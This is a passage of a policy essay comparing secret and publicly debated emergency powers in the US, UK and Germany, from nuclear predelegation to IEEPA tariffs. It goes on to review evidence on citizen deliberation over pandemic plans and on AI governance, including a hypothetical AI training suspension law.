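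Eisenhower worked hard on the wording because he worried that a commander might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and they would have to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. On the trustee view this looks close to ideal, since an elected leader with long military experience was using his own judgment on a question that few voters could have answered.

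But Eisenhower had also barred commanders from passing the authority further down without his approval. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific as a consultant, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had passed similar authority to subordinates who often lost radio contact with his headquarters. Few people knew the rule, so hardly anyone could notice that Felt had broken it.

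Insiders had other doubts. In January 1961 the White House aide McGeorge Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy kept the predelegation instructions, which stayed in force through the Cuban Missile Crisis. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded in January 1963 that predelegation was against the country's interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. He nevertheless recommended updated instructions in March 1964, and Lyndon Johnson approved them.

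Six months later, during the election campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, made statements about commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but according to the National Security Archive, Johnson did not correct the record. He won by a landslide. A voter who followed the campaign closely would have been misled about the policy, so the election could hardly have authorized it, even on a generous view of what voters delegate to a president.

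Predelegation became publicly known in the early 1980s, and the Archive obtained the instructions in 2001 with parts still blacked out. The Defense Department's representative had objected to releasing the rest because some of it related to current war plans. When the first papers came out in 1998, the White House would not comment, but other sources told reporters that some elements of the arrangement still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. No commander ever used the permission, but this doesn't show that the instructions were safe, because the attack that would have triggered them never came.

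### Orders waiting for a signature

Eisenhower's administration also began a collection of presidential emergency action documents. These are orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials write in advance for a president to sign in an emergency. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) reports that George W. Bush's officials revised the collection between 2004 and 2008 and added eight documents, bringing the total to 56. The Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, obtained more than 500 pages about the revision, but Bush's presidential library withheld another 6,000.

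Nobody has ever leaked or declassified a presidential emergency action document. Official reports from the 1960s describe documents that would have let a president detain "dangerous persons", censor the news and suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's imprisonment in court. In June 2008, Bush administration officials were still rewriting one of the documents after a Supreme Court ruling. The Brennan Center for Justice believes this was the ruling that upheld habeas corpus for prisoners at Guantanamo Bay.

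At least four documents seem to have concerned Section 706 of the Communications Act. During the Second World War, Congress let the president close or take over wire communications in a war or under the threat of one. One of Bush's officials noted that the wording was "very broad", and the Brennan Center warns that a president might use it to shut down much of the internet. The legislators who voted for this power were thinking of telephones and telegrams and could not have considered that use.

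A draft order authorizes nothing and can't add to the powers a president has from the Constitution and Congress. But a president who signs one in a crisis will have a finished legal text, while everybody who might object will be reading it for the first time. The law requires the executive to tell at least some members of Congress about even its most sensitive covert operations. No such rule covers these draft orders, and the Brennan Center has found no evidence that the relevant committees have seen them.

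The Center reported in May 2022 that no president had used any of the documents. In 2026, the journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in *The Secret 'Doomsday Book' That Enables Trump's Abuses of Power* that the Trump administration was using them widely, including in its deportation campaign. He drew on a private study by Joel McCleary, a former aide to Jimmy Carter. Because the documents are secret, outsiders can neither confirm nor disprove the claim.

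### A sanctions law that became a tariff law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act was public from the start. Congress passed it in 1977 partly because presidents had stretched a 1917 law on trading with wartime enemies far beyond its original purpose. Under the Act, a president who has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad may block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. For decades presidents used it mainly for sanctions, such as a ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone, so most Americans had no reason to notice it.

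Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency through a resolution of both houses, which did not need the president's signature. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in a deportation case that such resolutions were unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a law to end an emergency, and the president can veto it. Dozens of emergencies under the Act are still in force, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979.

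In a 2022 handbook for policymakers, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, urged Congress to forbid tariffs under the Act and to make new emergencies expire after 90 days unless it approved them. Congress adopted neither proposal.

In 2025 Donald Trump became the first president to impose tariffs under the Act. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and set tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and at least 10% on goods from every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145%. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not allow these tariffs. Importers had been paying them for about a year by then. A few days after the ruling, the Dayton Daily News' *Trump warns countries to abide by tariff deals despite Supreme Court decision* reported that Democratic senators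 had introduced a bill to refund the money with interest.

### Two British emergency laws

In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, in which the British government rehearsed its response to a severe flu pandemic. The organizers concluded that the country's plans could not cope with such a pandemic, and recommended considering changes to the law. Civil servants then drafted a pandemic influenza bill, which they meant to keep ready until a pandemic began. Few people outside government knew of the draft. The government published its report on the exercise only in October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained a copy.

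The draft gave ministers a head start when Covid-19 arrived. They introduced the Coronavirus Bill on March 19, 2020, and it became law on March 25. The House of Commons dealt with the bill, which was more than 300 pages long, in one day and held no vote on it as a whole. The Act let retired doctors and nurses return to work quickly, postponed local elections, relaxed some of the duties councils have to people who need care, and let the police detain people who might be infectious.

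Police misapplied their power almost immediately. A court fined a woman £660 after she refused to tell officers at Newcastle station who she was or why she was traveling, and the police later admitted that they had charged her under the wrong law. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the early charges under the Act and found that every one was a mistake. The rush in March 2020 may have contributed more to these errors than the years of quiet drafting, but outside lawyers might have predicted some of the confusion if they had seen the text in 2018.

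The Act expired after two years, and MPs had to vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. They renewed the powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, after a 90-minute debate, and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. In October 2021 they renewed them without a recorded vote. MPs could accept or reject the powers only as a package, so a member could not vote to end the police power while keeping the support for hospitals.

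Britain already had a general law for emergencies. Fuel protests and floods in 2000 and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 had persuaded the government that its old powers were out of date. In 2003 it published a draft of what became the Civil Contingencies Act and asked for comments, and a committee of both houses of Parliament examined it. Critics objected that the draft counted a threat to political or economic stability as an emergency and would have made emergency regulations harder to challenge under the Human Rights Act. The government dropped both provisions.

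Under the final Act, ministers can make emergency regulations only if existing law may not be good enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers cannot use them to ban strikes or change the Human Rights Act.

Ministers decided not to use this Act in 2020, saying they had known about the virus early enough to pass ordinary legislation. They imposed England's first lockdown under a public health law from 1984, which let them make rules before Parliament approved them. The rules took effect on March 26, and the Commons did not debate them until May 4. That December, the Court of Appeal held that the 1984 law allowed the lockdown. Jonathan Sumption, a retired Supreme Court judge, argued in a lecture that the government should have used the 2004 Act, which would have given Parliament much more control.

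### Ten years of argument in West Germany

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, had few provisions for emergencies. This was deliberate, because presidents in the 1920s and 1930s had governed by emergency decree, and the Nazis had used the same power in 1933 to suspend civil rights. In 1960 the interior minister, Gerhard Schröder (not the later chancellor), proposed giving the government broad powers to rule by decree, and called an emergency "the hour of the executive". He needed a two-thirds majority in both chambers to change the Basic Law, and the opposition Social Democrats refused to support him.

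Unions, students, professors and writers campaigned against one draft of the Emergency Acts after another. In May 1968, tens of thousands of people marched on Bonn, the capital. The Social Democrats had joined the government by then, and on May 30 the Bundestag passed the acts by 384 votes to 100.

The final text was very different from Schröder's. The Bundestag, rather than the government, decides whether the country is in a state of defense, by a two-thirds majority. If the Bundestag can't meet, a small committee from both chambers acts in its place. The government may not interfere with the Constitutional Court's work or use its emergency powers against strikes. The amendments also gave citizens a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order.

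Much of the debate was crude. Opponents called the measures "NS laws", using initials that could stand for either "emergency" or "National Socialist". A citizen could have heard this slogan for years without learning who would declare a state of defense. Germany has never declared one. It has used another part of the amendments to send soldiers to help after floods, and few Germans object.

### What scrutiny secured

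Open scrutiny removed some dangerous clauses. The British government gave up an overly broad definition of emergency in 2003, and Schröder's rule by decree didn't survive the 1960s. But Eisenhower's secret instructions were also carefully drafted, with clear triggers and an end condition. Scrutiny mattered more after the drafting, because many people then knew the rules and could complain if someone broke them, whereas Felt's subordinates had only Felt's word for what Eisenhower had allowed.

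Scrutiny of one law did not stop governments from choosing another. In 2020, British ministers had a carefully limited emergency law available but used the 1984 law instead, which gave Parliament less control. Germany handled Covid-19 mainly under its infection law, without using its emergency constitution. Within days of losing in the Supreme Court, Trump announced a new global tariff under a different statute.

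That statute caps tariffs at 15% and lets them last 150 days without Congress's approval, while the president had claimed that the 1977 Act set no limit at all. Mayer Brown's *Congressional Affairs Quarterly Update* (2026) described the administration as scrambling in April to put other tariffs in place before these expired in July. If parliament passed the invented AI Training Suspension Act without barring ministers from suspending training under any other law, they might likewise use another law to continue a suspension past the Act's 30-day limit.

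Six chosen cases cannot show that public attention leads to better emergency powers. The low-attention cases are famous partly because something about them alarmed people, while little-noticed plans that worked tend to stay obscure. In 1932, for example, Congress gave the Federal Reserve an emergency power to lend to businesses outside the banking system. Few people remembered this power when the Fed used it to rescue the insurer AIG in 2008. Many economists think the rescue helped prevent a much worse collapse.

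The safeguards in the two heavily scrutinized laws, meanwhile, have never been fully tested by a frightened government. Even the German improvements may owe less to public debate than to the rule that forced the government to win over the Social Democrats. Protest and party bargaining happened together, so we can't tell from one case how much each contributed.

### What judges ask for

American judges ask whether Congress made the decision, not whether the public understood the law. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its power to make laws, but it may let officials fill in the details if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, a phrase from a 1928 tariff case. The test is easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has used it to strike down acts of Congress only in 1935.

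Under the major questions doctrine, judges require officials who claim a power of great economic or political importance to point to words in a law that clearly grant it. In 2022 the Supreme Court would not read a duty to ensure safe workplaces as permission to require vaccination or testing for 84 million workers. In 2023 it would not read a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules in an emergency as permission to cancel $430 billion of debt.

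In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine justices held that the 1977 Act does not authorize tariffs. The government relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports. The six answered that the Act lists many powers without mentioning tariffs or duties, and that the government could not name any other law in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The Act also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so part of the Act would be unconstitutional if "regulate" included taxing.

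Only three of the six, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute settled the case. The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency laws, which Congress words broadly so that presidents can handle events nobody foresaw. Roberts disagreed, quoting a 1952 opinion that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He wrote that Congress therefore has good reason to speak clearly when it grants them. Only three justices signed that part of the opinion, so it does not bind lower courts.

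Gorsuch came closest to the deliberative theorist's concern. Citing an earlier case, he noted that rules requiring clear words keep Congress from legislating on a sensitive topic "inadvertently or without due deliberation". But he meant deliberation by members of Congress. He wrote that a phrase such as "tax on imported goods" would have been enough, so Congress could satisfy the Court even if voters never heard of the phrase.

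The ruling leaves it unclear whether a president could use the 1977 Act to halt AI training. The Act expressly lets the president "prohibit" dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, which might cover an AI company's sales to foreign customers. It would be much harder to apply those words to a training run by an American company for American customers. But Gorsuch accepts that the major questions doctrine may have less force where the president has his own constitutional powers, such as in military matters, and the government would probably argue that a dangerous AI system is a military matter.

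German judges set a stricter rule. According to Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, German constitutional law requires an explicit delegation in a statute for any interference with freedom or property, because the people pass their authority to the legislature through elections. In the 1970s the Constitutional Court developed the essential-matters doctrine, which requires parliament itself to settle the questions that matter most for basic rights. The American major questions doctrine allows Congress to let a president decide almost anything if it says so clearly, but in Germany even a clear delegation is invalid if it hands an essential decision to a minister.

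A 1978 case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar applied the rule to a dangerous technology. Opponents argued that the Atomic Energy Act was too vague to allow a new type of reactor, the fast breeder. The Constitutional Court agreed that parliament had to decide whether to permit such reactors, but held that it had already done so. The Court also allowed the Act to require that safety measures match the "state of science and technology" without listing them, because a list would soon be out of date. If later events undermined the original decision, parliament might have to reconsider it. By the same reasoning, a German version of the invented Act could probably let the testing institute update its test, as long as parliament itself decided that a failed test could lead to a suspension.

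The Constitutional Court has defended the rule partly on the grounds that a parliamentary procedure gives the public an opportunity to form and express its views, but it does not check whether the public did so. During the pandemic, German states at first closed businesses under a general clause in the infection law. Some judges came to doubt that this was enough, and in November 2020 parliament added a list of permitted measures. Both chambers passed the change on the same day. Parliament had now explicitly authorized the measures, but the public had had very little time to study the text.

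### When rival parties agree

Chachko and Linos (2024) argue in *Emergency Powers for Good* that when a government acts without clear permission from the legislature, support from the leaders of every major party should count in its favor. They mean measures that transform a society, such as the European Union's pandemic recovery plan, which almost doubled the Union's budget. Courts normally ask whether an emergency measure is necessary and proportionate to ending the emergency. Chachko and Linos think a transformative measure can never honestly pass that test, because it is meant to do more than restore the old situation.

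Chachko and Linos would have courts uphold a transformative measure if it follows a severe crisis, the government acts openly and for a limited time, the measure has broad support across parties, and it does not discriminate against vulnerable groups, even indirectly. Joe Biden's student loan plan fails their test because nobody in the opposing party supported it. Trump's border wall also fails, because Congress voted twice to oppose it. George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes. Chachko and Linos admit serious doubts about whether Congress had authorized it, but President-elect Barack Obama and the Democratic leaders of both houses supported it.

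The car rescue also shows how far leaders and the public can differ. A few days before Bush acted, the House passed a rescue bill, and the Senate voted 52 to 35 to advance one, short of the 60 votes needed. Most legislators who voted were therefore in favor, which supports Chachko and Linos's reading. But in a CNN poll that month, about six in ten Americans opposed helping the car companies. A trustee theorist could defend the leaders for using their own judgment, while a deliberative theorist would say that they still had to persuade the public.

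Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, call the consensus requirement arbitrary and point out that fear in a crisis can create false agreement. Their organization, the AFP Foundation (2024), calls the framework an attempt to get around the democratic process. Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, reply that support from both parties only puts "a thumb on the scale". They rely on the discrimination test and time limits to guard against panic, and they intend their framework only for stable democracies with strong courts.

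The Coronavirus Act partly supports the critics, because nearly every party accepted it and nobody fixed the police power before it caused trouble. But leaders who agree during a crisis at least know what the emergency is, unlike legislators who passed a plan ten years earlier. The leaders' agreement substitutes for a missing statute, and it does little to meet Scarry's demand that a country do its thinking beforehand.

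Chachko and Linos would judge measures that only restore the earlier situation, such as lockdowns, by the ordinary test of necessity and proportionality. A 30-day suspension of AI training would probably be one of these measures. A permanent ban, or a government takeover of the AI companies, would be transformative. The opposition's support for such a measure would be valuable evidence, because a party out of power has little reason to give its rivals control of an industry. The evidence would be weaker if both parties depended on donations from the one AI company that the ban exempted.

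## Does public deliberation improve contingency plans or make them more accepted?

No government put any of those six plans to a mini-public before using or shelving it. But American officials and researchers have sometimes asked ordinary citizens to consider possible future emergencies. The table lists four cases.

| Subject | Who took part | How they came to be there | What officials did with the result |
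|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets scarce flu vaccine first (2005) | About 250 citizens in four states, and 50 people from interested organizations | Volunteers, unpaid | Mentioned it in the national pandemic plan |
| Closing schools and canceling events in a pandemic (2006) | 259 citizens in four cities, and 50 people from affected organizations | Volunteers, mostly recruited by email, unpaid | Used it as one of eight sources for federal guidance |
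| Who gets a ventilator in a disaster (Maryland, published 2018) | 324 people at 15 forums | Members of the public and professionals, in separate forums | Researchers used it to draft a statewide framework |
| NASA's plans for asteroids (2014) | About 180 citizens in Phoenix and Boston | Applicants, chosen to reflect the local population | NASA had early results before it chose a mission design |

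### Who gets the first vaccine?

The American health department's first pandemic influenza plan, released in 2004, did not settle who should get the vaccine in the early months, when it would be scarce. *Citizen Voices on Pandemic Flu Choices* (2005), by the Public Engagement Pilot Project on Pandemic Influenza, describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and its partners put the question to the public. On a Saturday in August 2005, 101 people in Atlanta heard a talk on influenza, worked through practice ethical dilemmas and discussed five possible goals for vaccination at fourteen tables.

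Ten tables put limiting the wider effects on society first, and four chose saving the people most at risk. When participants ranked the goals individually, 65 put the social goal first and 11 put saving those at risk first. But when the facilitator asked whether all of society's caretakers should go first, most people who raised their hands preferred to split the vaccine. Hardly anyone wanted a lottery. The final recommendation was that officials should use the fewest doses needed to keep society running and give the rest to the people most likely to die.

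Expert advisers to the health department had met separately and put people at high risk ahead of most essential workers. In its November 2005 plan, the department noted that the advisers' expertise was mainly in health, and that the public meetings had highlighted the importance of preserving essential services. This is some evidence that deliberation can improve a plan, because the citizens were weighing a question of value that medical training doesn't answer.

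The groups' agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the organizers wrote the five goals that the Atlanta participants ranked. Citizens in Massachusetts, Nebraska and Oregon then had half a day to react to a finished statement, and about half of those in Nebraska wanted to change it. The University of Nebraska Public Policy Center (2008) evaluated a second round of meetings, held in 2007 in New Mexico, New York, Wisconsin and North Carolina. According to the federal guidance that followed, participants in that round rated protecting children among the most important goals. Participants in 2005 had shown little support for putting young people first.

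People who did not attend had trouble even learning the result. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported the ranking wrongly under a misleading headline and corrected it three days later. Lafont hopes that mini-publics will start a wider public discussion, but that depends on accurate reporting.

### Closing schools before anyone nearby is sick

A year later the CDC asked whether people would accept measures that disrupted everybody's lives. The Keystone Center's *The Public Engagement Project on Community Control Measures for Pandemic Influenza* (2007) covers one-day meetings in Atlanta, Seattle, Syracuse and Lincoln, Nebraska. (The Center is a nonprofit that runs public discussions.) Participants considered a package of five measures for a severe pandemic:

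- keeping sick people at home
- keeping the healthy people who live with them at home
- canceling large gatherings
- closing schools and large day care centers
- changing work schedules

On average, at least 83% of citizens supported each measure. Support for the whole package averaged 64% with the four cities counted equally, or about 60% when weighted by attendance. It was 96% in Lincoln but 30% in Seattle, and the organizers could not explain the difference.

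Evaluators from the University of Nebraska surveyed participants before and after the meetings.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knew roughly how many Americans die of flu in a typical year | 42.6% | 83.5% |
| Could identify the option that would not help control a pandemic | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| Knew how many Americans could fall ill in a severe pandemic | 21.8% | 34.0% |
| Thought the control measures should be mandatory | 82.4% | 74.8% |

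Participants learned something, but two-thirds of them still didn't know how many people might fall ill, and the case for closing schools depends heavily on that number. One participant later heard a CDC official say on the radio that closing schools was ineffective, and thought the group might have decided differently if it had known this.

Participants' views changed less than their knowledge did. The acceptability of canceling large events rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation, while opinion on closing schools hardly changed. Participants found several measures more acceptable after discussion but became less willing to make them compulsory. This distinction would matter for the invented AI Training Suspension Act, because people might agree that companies should pause after a failed test but still hesitate to let a minister force them to.

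In the three cities where organizers asked participants when to start, the most popular answer on average was when the disease first reached the United States. People in Syracuse leaned toward waiting until it reached their state, but seemed readier to act early after experts reminded them that infected people can spread the disease before they feel ill. Lay people can evidently discuss when a power should take effect as well as whether it should exist.

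However, the participants were much more educated than their communities. About a third had graduate degrees, compared with 5% of people locally. Only 5% had never been to college, compared with 40% locally. People who can't work from home, and who would lose the most if schools closed, were probably underrepresented.

CDC officials cited the project several times in their February 2007 guidance but did not explicitly adopt its thirteen recommendations. The evaluators could not separate the project's influence from that of the other sources. Several participants had asked for a "report card" showing what officials did with their advice.

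### Ventilators and asteroids

The people from affected organizations who met after the 2006 forums also wanted the government to pay for local discussions about how to share scarce equipment. Maryland later held such discussions. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Daugherty Biddison et al., 2018) describes half-day forums across the state on who should get a ventilator in an influenza pandemic. Trained facilitators led small groups through six ethical principles, and participants filled in surveys before and after.

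Participants wanted to give priority to patients who were likely to survive in the short and long term, but did not want survival to be the only consideration. They disagreed most with the experts about taking a ventilator away. Expert guidance generally treats removing a ventilator from a patient who is not recovering as ethically the same as never providing one, but many participants disagreed. This helped planners, since families might resist a rule that an ethics committee considered sound. In 2019 Daugherty Biddison and her colleagues published a framework for Maryland hospitals that drew on the forums.

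NASA's forum dealt with a danger that nobody has experience of, an asteroid heading for Earth. In November 2014 ECAST, a network of universities and science museums, gathered citizens in Phoenix and Boston. They received background material, then sat at tables with facilitators and discussed how to find asteroids and what to do about one on course to hit Earth. The options included evacuating the impact area, hitting the asteroid with a spacecraft and deflecting it with a nuclear explosion.

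The participants also compared two designs for a mission to bring asteroid material closer to Earth. One would have captured a small asteroid whole, and the other would have picked up a boulder from a larger one. Most seem to have preferred the boulder design, partly because it could teach NASA about deflecting asteroids. NASA chose that design in March 2015, but it had engineering reasons too, and in 2017 the government canceled the mission. The forum shows that citizens can discuss an unfamiliar and improbable emergency. It provides little evidence about whether deliberation makes a plan more accepted, because no asteroid has forced anyone to carry out the plan.

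### What happened when Covid-19 came

When Covid-19 vaccines arrived in December 2020, the CDC's advisers faced the dilemma that participants in Atlanta had discussed in 2005. They put health workers and nursing home residents first, followed by people aged 75 and over and frontline essential workers, such as teachers and grocery staff. The second group included about 30 million workers, which is hard to reconcile with the 2005 condition of using the fewest doses that would keep society running. In January 2021 the federal government urged states to vaccinate everyone over 65, and states adopted different policies. The 2005 discussions may have influenced some officials, but they didn't settle who should be vaccinated first.

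Carter Mecher is a more direct link between the 2006 project and the closures. The Keystone Center lists him among those at its national meeting, when he was a White House adviser on medical preparedness. He helped write the 2007 guidance, and in early 2020 he emailed other officials urging them to close schools quickly. Most states closed schools in mid-March, about two months after the first confirmed American case. The trigger that many citizens chose in 2006 would have closed schools in January, when almost nobody knew how severe the disease was.

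Participants in the meetings also identified a practical gap in the plans. They warned that workers would not stay at home if they would lose their wages or jobs, and the organizations' representatives proposed a "Pandemic Leave" law to cover illness in the family and closed schools. Legislators had thirteen years to write a better law than the temporary paid leave that Congress passed in a few days in March 2020. That law left out companies with 500 or more employees, and its requirement ended that December.

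The 2020 restrictions went much further than the five measures the participants had considered, none of which closed businesses or told healthy people with no sick relatives to stay at home. Yet when Czeisler and colleagues surveyed Americans for the CDC in May 2020, 79.5% supported stay-at-home orders and the closing of nonessential businesses. Few of them had probably heard of the 2006 meetings. So people may accept a drastic response without any public deliberation beforehand, at least while they are frightened. The acceptance didn't last everywhere. By September 2021, according to Kaiser Health News, at least 26 states had passed laws limiting public health powers. Nobody knows whether a wider discussion beforehand would have prevented that reaction.

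Maryland seems never to have rationed ventilators, so its framework went unused. In 2020 doctors at the University of Pittsburgh published a model policy that also ranked patients mainly by their chances of survival, and many hospitals adopted it. Disability rights groups objected that counting long-term survival would give disabled people lower priority, and Pennsylvania changed its guidelines. A random sample of a hundred people might include only a few with a serious disability, so a majority could endorse such a rule without hearing the strongest objection to it.

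### Would people who weren't there accept the result?

Participants in 2006 tended to agree that the process would increase public support for whatever officials decided, but nobody tested this on the rest of the public.

In survey experiments on the general idea, researchers typically describe a political decision, randomly vary whether politicians made it alone or with a mini-public, and ask respondents how legitimate it seems. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) found that a mini-public can raise perceived legitimacy. In *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts*, Pow, van Dijk and Marien (2020) concluded that people are more willing to accept a mini-public when they see its members as like themselves. That would be a weakness of the 2006 meetings, where a factory worker might have found few people like himself.

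The government's response can reverse the benefit of deliberation. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023), in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?*, gave 3,102 Belgians different accounts of a decision. Compared with a decision by elected representatives alone, a mini-public tended to raise political support if the government adopted its recommendations, and lowered it if the government did not. A minister who convenes citizens to look at the Act and then ignores their recommendations could be less trusted than if she had not consulted them.

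Procedures also seem to matter much less than results. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, ran a large number of experiments and found that by far the strongest influence on whether people accepted a decision was whether they liked it. Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023) surveyed 15 Western European countries and found that support for citizens' assemblies was highest among people who distrusted political elites, but also depended partly on whether people expected the assembly to agree with them. A mini-public will therefore probably do little to make an engineer accept a suspension in which she loses her job.

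All these respondents knew about the mini-public because researchers had just told them. Oregon offers a more realistic test. A panel of randomly chosen citizens there studies some ballot measures, and every voter receives its findings in the official pamphlet. In 2010 the panelists opposed a measure on longer prison sentences by 21 votes to 3, but it passed with 57% of the vote. Fewer than half of the voters had heard of the panel. In an experiment, people who read the panel's statement became much less likely to support the measure. A mini-public can evidently change minds if people read its findings, but mailing them to every household may not be enough to get people to read them.

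### Do people want to be asked?

The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse doubted that most Americans want to deliberate. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), they reported a 1998 survey in which 86% agreed that elected officials would help the country more if they stopped talking and just took action, and 60% agreed that compromise in politics was really selling out one's principles. Nearly a third would have left decisions to independent experts, and about the same share would have left them to successful business people.

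On their account, people would rather not take part in politics and do so mainly to stop selfish politicians from exploiting them. They want people with nothing to gain to govern out of sight. An emergency plan written by neutral experts would suit them well, and a campaign to make everyone study it would annoy them.

Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010) challenged this in *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?* They suspected that people were rejecting politics as they knew it, not discussion itself. When they asked about discussion and compromise in more favorable terms, large majorities approved, including many who had agreed with the stealth statements. They then invited people to a real online discussion with their own member of Congress. Interest was much wider than the skeptics had expected and strongest among groups that usually participate less in politics, such as younger and lower-income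 people.

The flu meetings fit both accounts. People gave up a Saturday without pay and said they enjoyed the discussion, but none of the four cities in 2006 reached its target of 100 participants, and Lincoln drew only 34. Participants also wanted others to make the decisions. When the meetings ended, 36% thought a local health department should decide on control measures, compared with 5% for state government and 4% for individuals. The 2005 groups also wanted health experts, not politicians, to choose exactly who would get the vaccine. People may be glad to discuss a plan's goals and still want specialists to run it.

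Neblo's invitation offered an hour with a powerful person and a topic already in the news, which contingency plans usually lack. An invitation to spend four weekends discussing a power that may never be used would probably appeal to fewer people.

### Citizens and AI since 2023

Companies, governments and campaigners have run many public deliberations on AI in the past three years. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held one of the largest in 2023, in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should give advice and how humanlike they should be. Later forums discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that the program has grown into a consortium of several companies. Rose worked on the program at Meta, so he is not a neutral judge of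 it.

In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, and Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans what principles a chatbot should follow, and Anthropic trained a model on the answers. On April 21, 2024, a Belgian citizens' panel approved nine messages for Belgian and EU policymakers. Missions Publiques (2024), a consultancy that runs citizens' panels, summarizes the messages as a call for AI that works for everybody and leaves no one behind. Rose also mentions a civic assembly in Snohomish, Washington, and citizens' panels in Utah. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to put such assemblies at the center of international AI governance.

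The European Union came closest to combining AI with emergency planning. Its Citizens' Panel on Preparedness met over three weekends between March 20 and May 24, 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *EU seeks citizens' support for preparedness*. The 150 members made 20 recommendations on topics such as warning systems, preparedness education and volunteering. The European Commission (2026) said these would feed into its preparedness strategy. The panel's themes mostly covered what citizens should know and do in a crisis, and did not include which powers governments should have.

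A separate European assembly, the Democratic Odyssey, went a little further. Its charter, published in *Ten democratic ways to crisis resilience*, includes the principles "Transparency is non-negotiable" and "Educate to Anticipate". Both would apply to a hidden emergency power, but neither helps anyone decide what should trigger it.

The next European panel covered AI. Recruiters went door to door in randomly selected places in all 27 member states, according to the European Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe*, and a lottery chose 150 members from those who were interested. This method is far better than using an email list, though it still missed people who turned the recruiters away. Interpreters let everyone speak their own language, according to Missions Publiques' *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience*.

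The panel finished on November 22, 2026, after three weekends. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* lists ten topics, including AI and crisis preparedness, and 23 recommendations, about two per topic. The announcement does not indicate that members considered AI and crisis preparedness together.

None of these deliberations is known to have asked citizens whether a government should be able to halt AI training, or what it should do after a jump in AI capabilities. This isn't very surprising, since companies that pay for a forum tend to ask about their products, and governments that want broad advice tend to ask broad questions. Even Rose, who wants the public to set the agenda, would leave experts to manage "issues beyond public view (e.g., national security)". A government could easily put a shutdown power in that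 category.

Rose also argues that public involvement restores trust, and cites Taiwan, where trust in the government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after the digital minister Audrey Tang and others introduced new forms of participation. But much of that rise could be due to either the election of a president from a different party in 2016 or the government's unusual success at keeping Covid-19 out in 2020.

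### Could AI make deliberation cheaper?

The 2006 meetings used about one facilitator for every ten people. At that rate, the 2023 forum of 1,545 people would have needed about 155 facilitators. Stanford ran the 2023 discussions on its own video platform, where software manages the speaking queue and prompts people who have been quiet.

AI can also help write a group's conclusions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a system to read the opinions in a small group and draft a statement its members could endorse (*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, 2024). More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards. The advantage was modest, but the system can serve many groups at once.

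Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, expects AI tools to let tens of thousands of people take part in small groups. The tools could also translate, explain technical documents in plain language, and track what officials did with each recommendation. That tracking would give the 2006 participants their report card. Fort Collins, Colorado, has already used AI to analyze more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land.

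Cheaper and faster deliberation would help most with the triggers Ovadya and colleagues describe, in which a stated event starts a public process instead of a fixed response. If a system failed the institute's test on a Monday, an online forum might report by the weekend, whereas a conventional mini-public would need weeks just to recruit its members. But Weinberg warns that speed works against reflection, and that a summary of 50,000 comments produced in two days may be tidy even if no participants understood each other.

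Weinberg also worries about what summaries leave out. If 200 of 10,000 people raise a problem that affects only their neighborhood, software may fold it into a general category or drop it. In a forum on the Act, the 200 might be patients waiting for a drug that researchers are developing with AI. The summary can also report agreement where people were split, and participants cannot easily check it. Weinberg proposes that organizers show people how the software classified their comments and let them object. Evaluators should also test whether each tool preserves minority views as well as human readers do, and reject those that fail. No international standard yet requires these steps.

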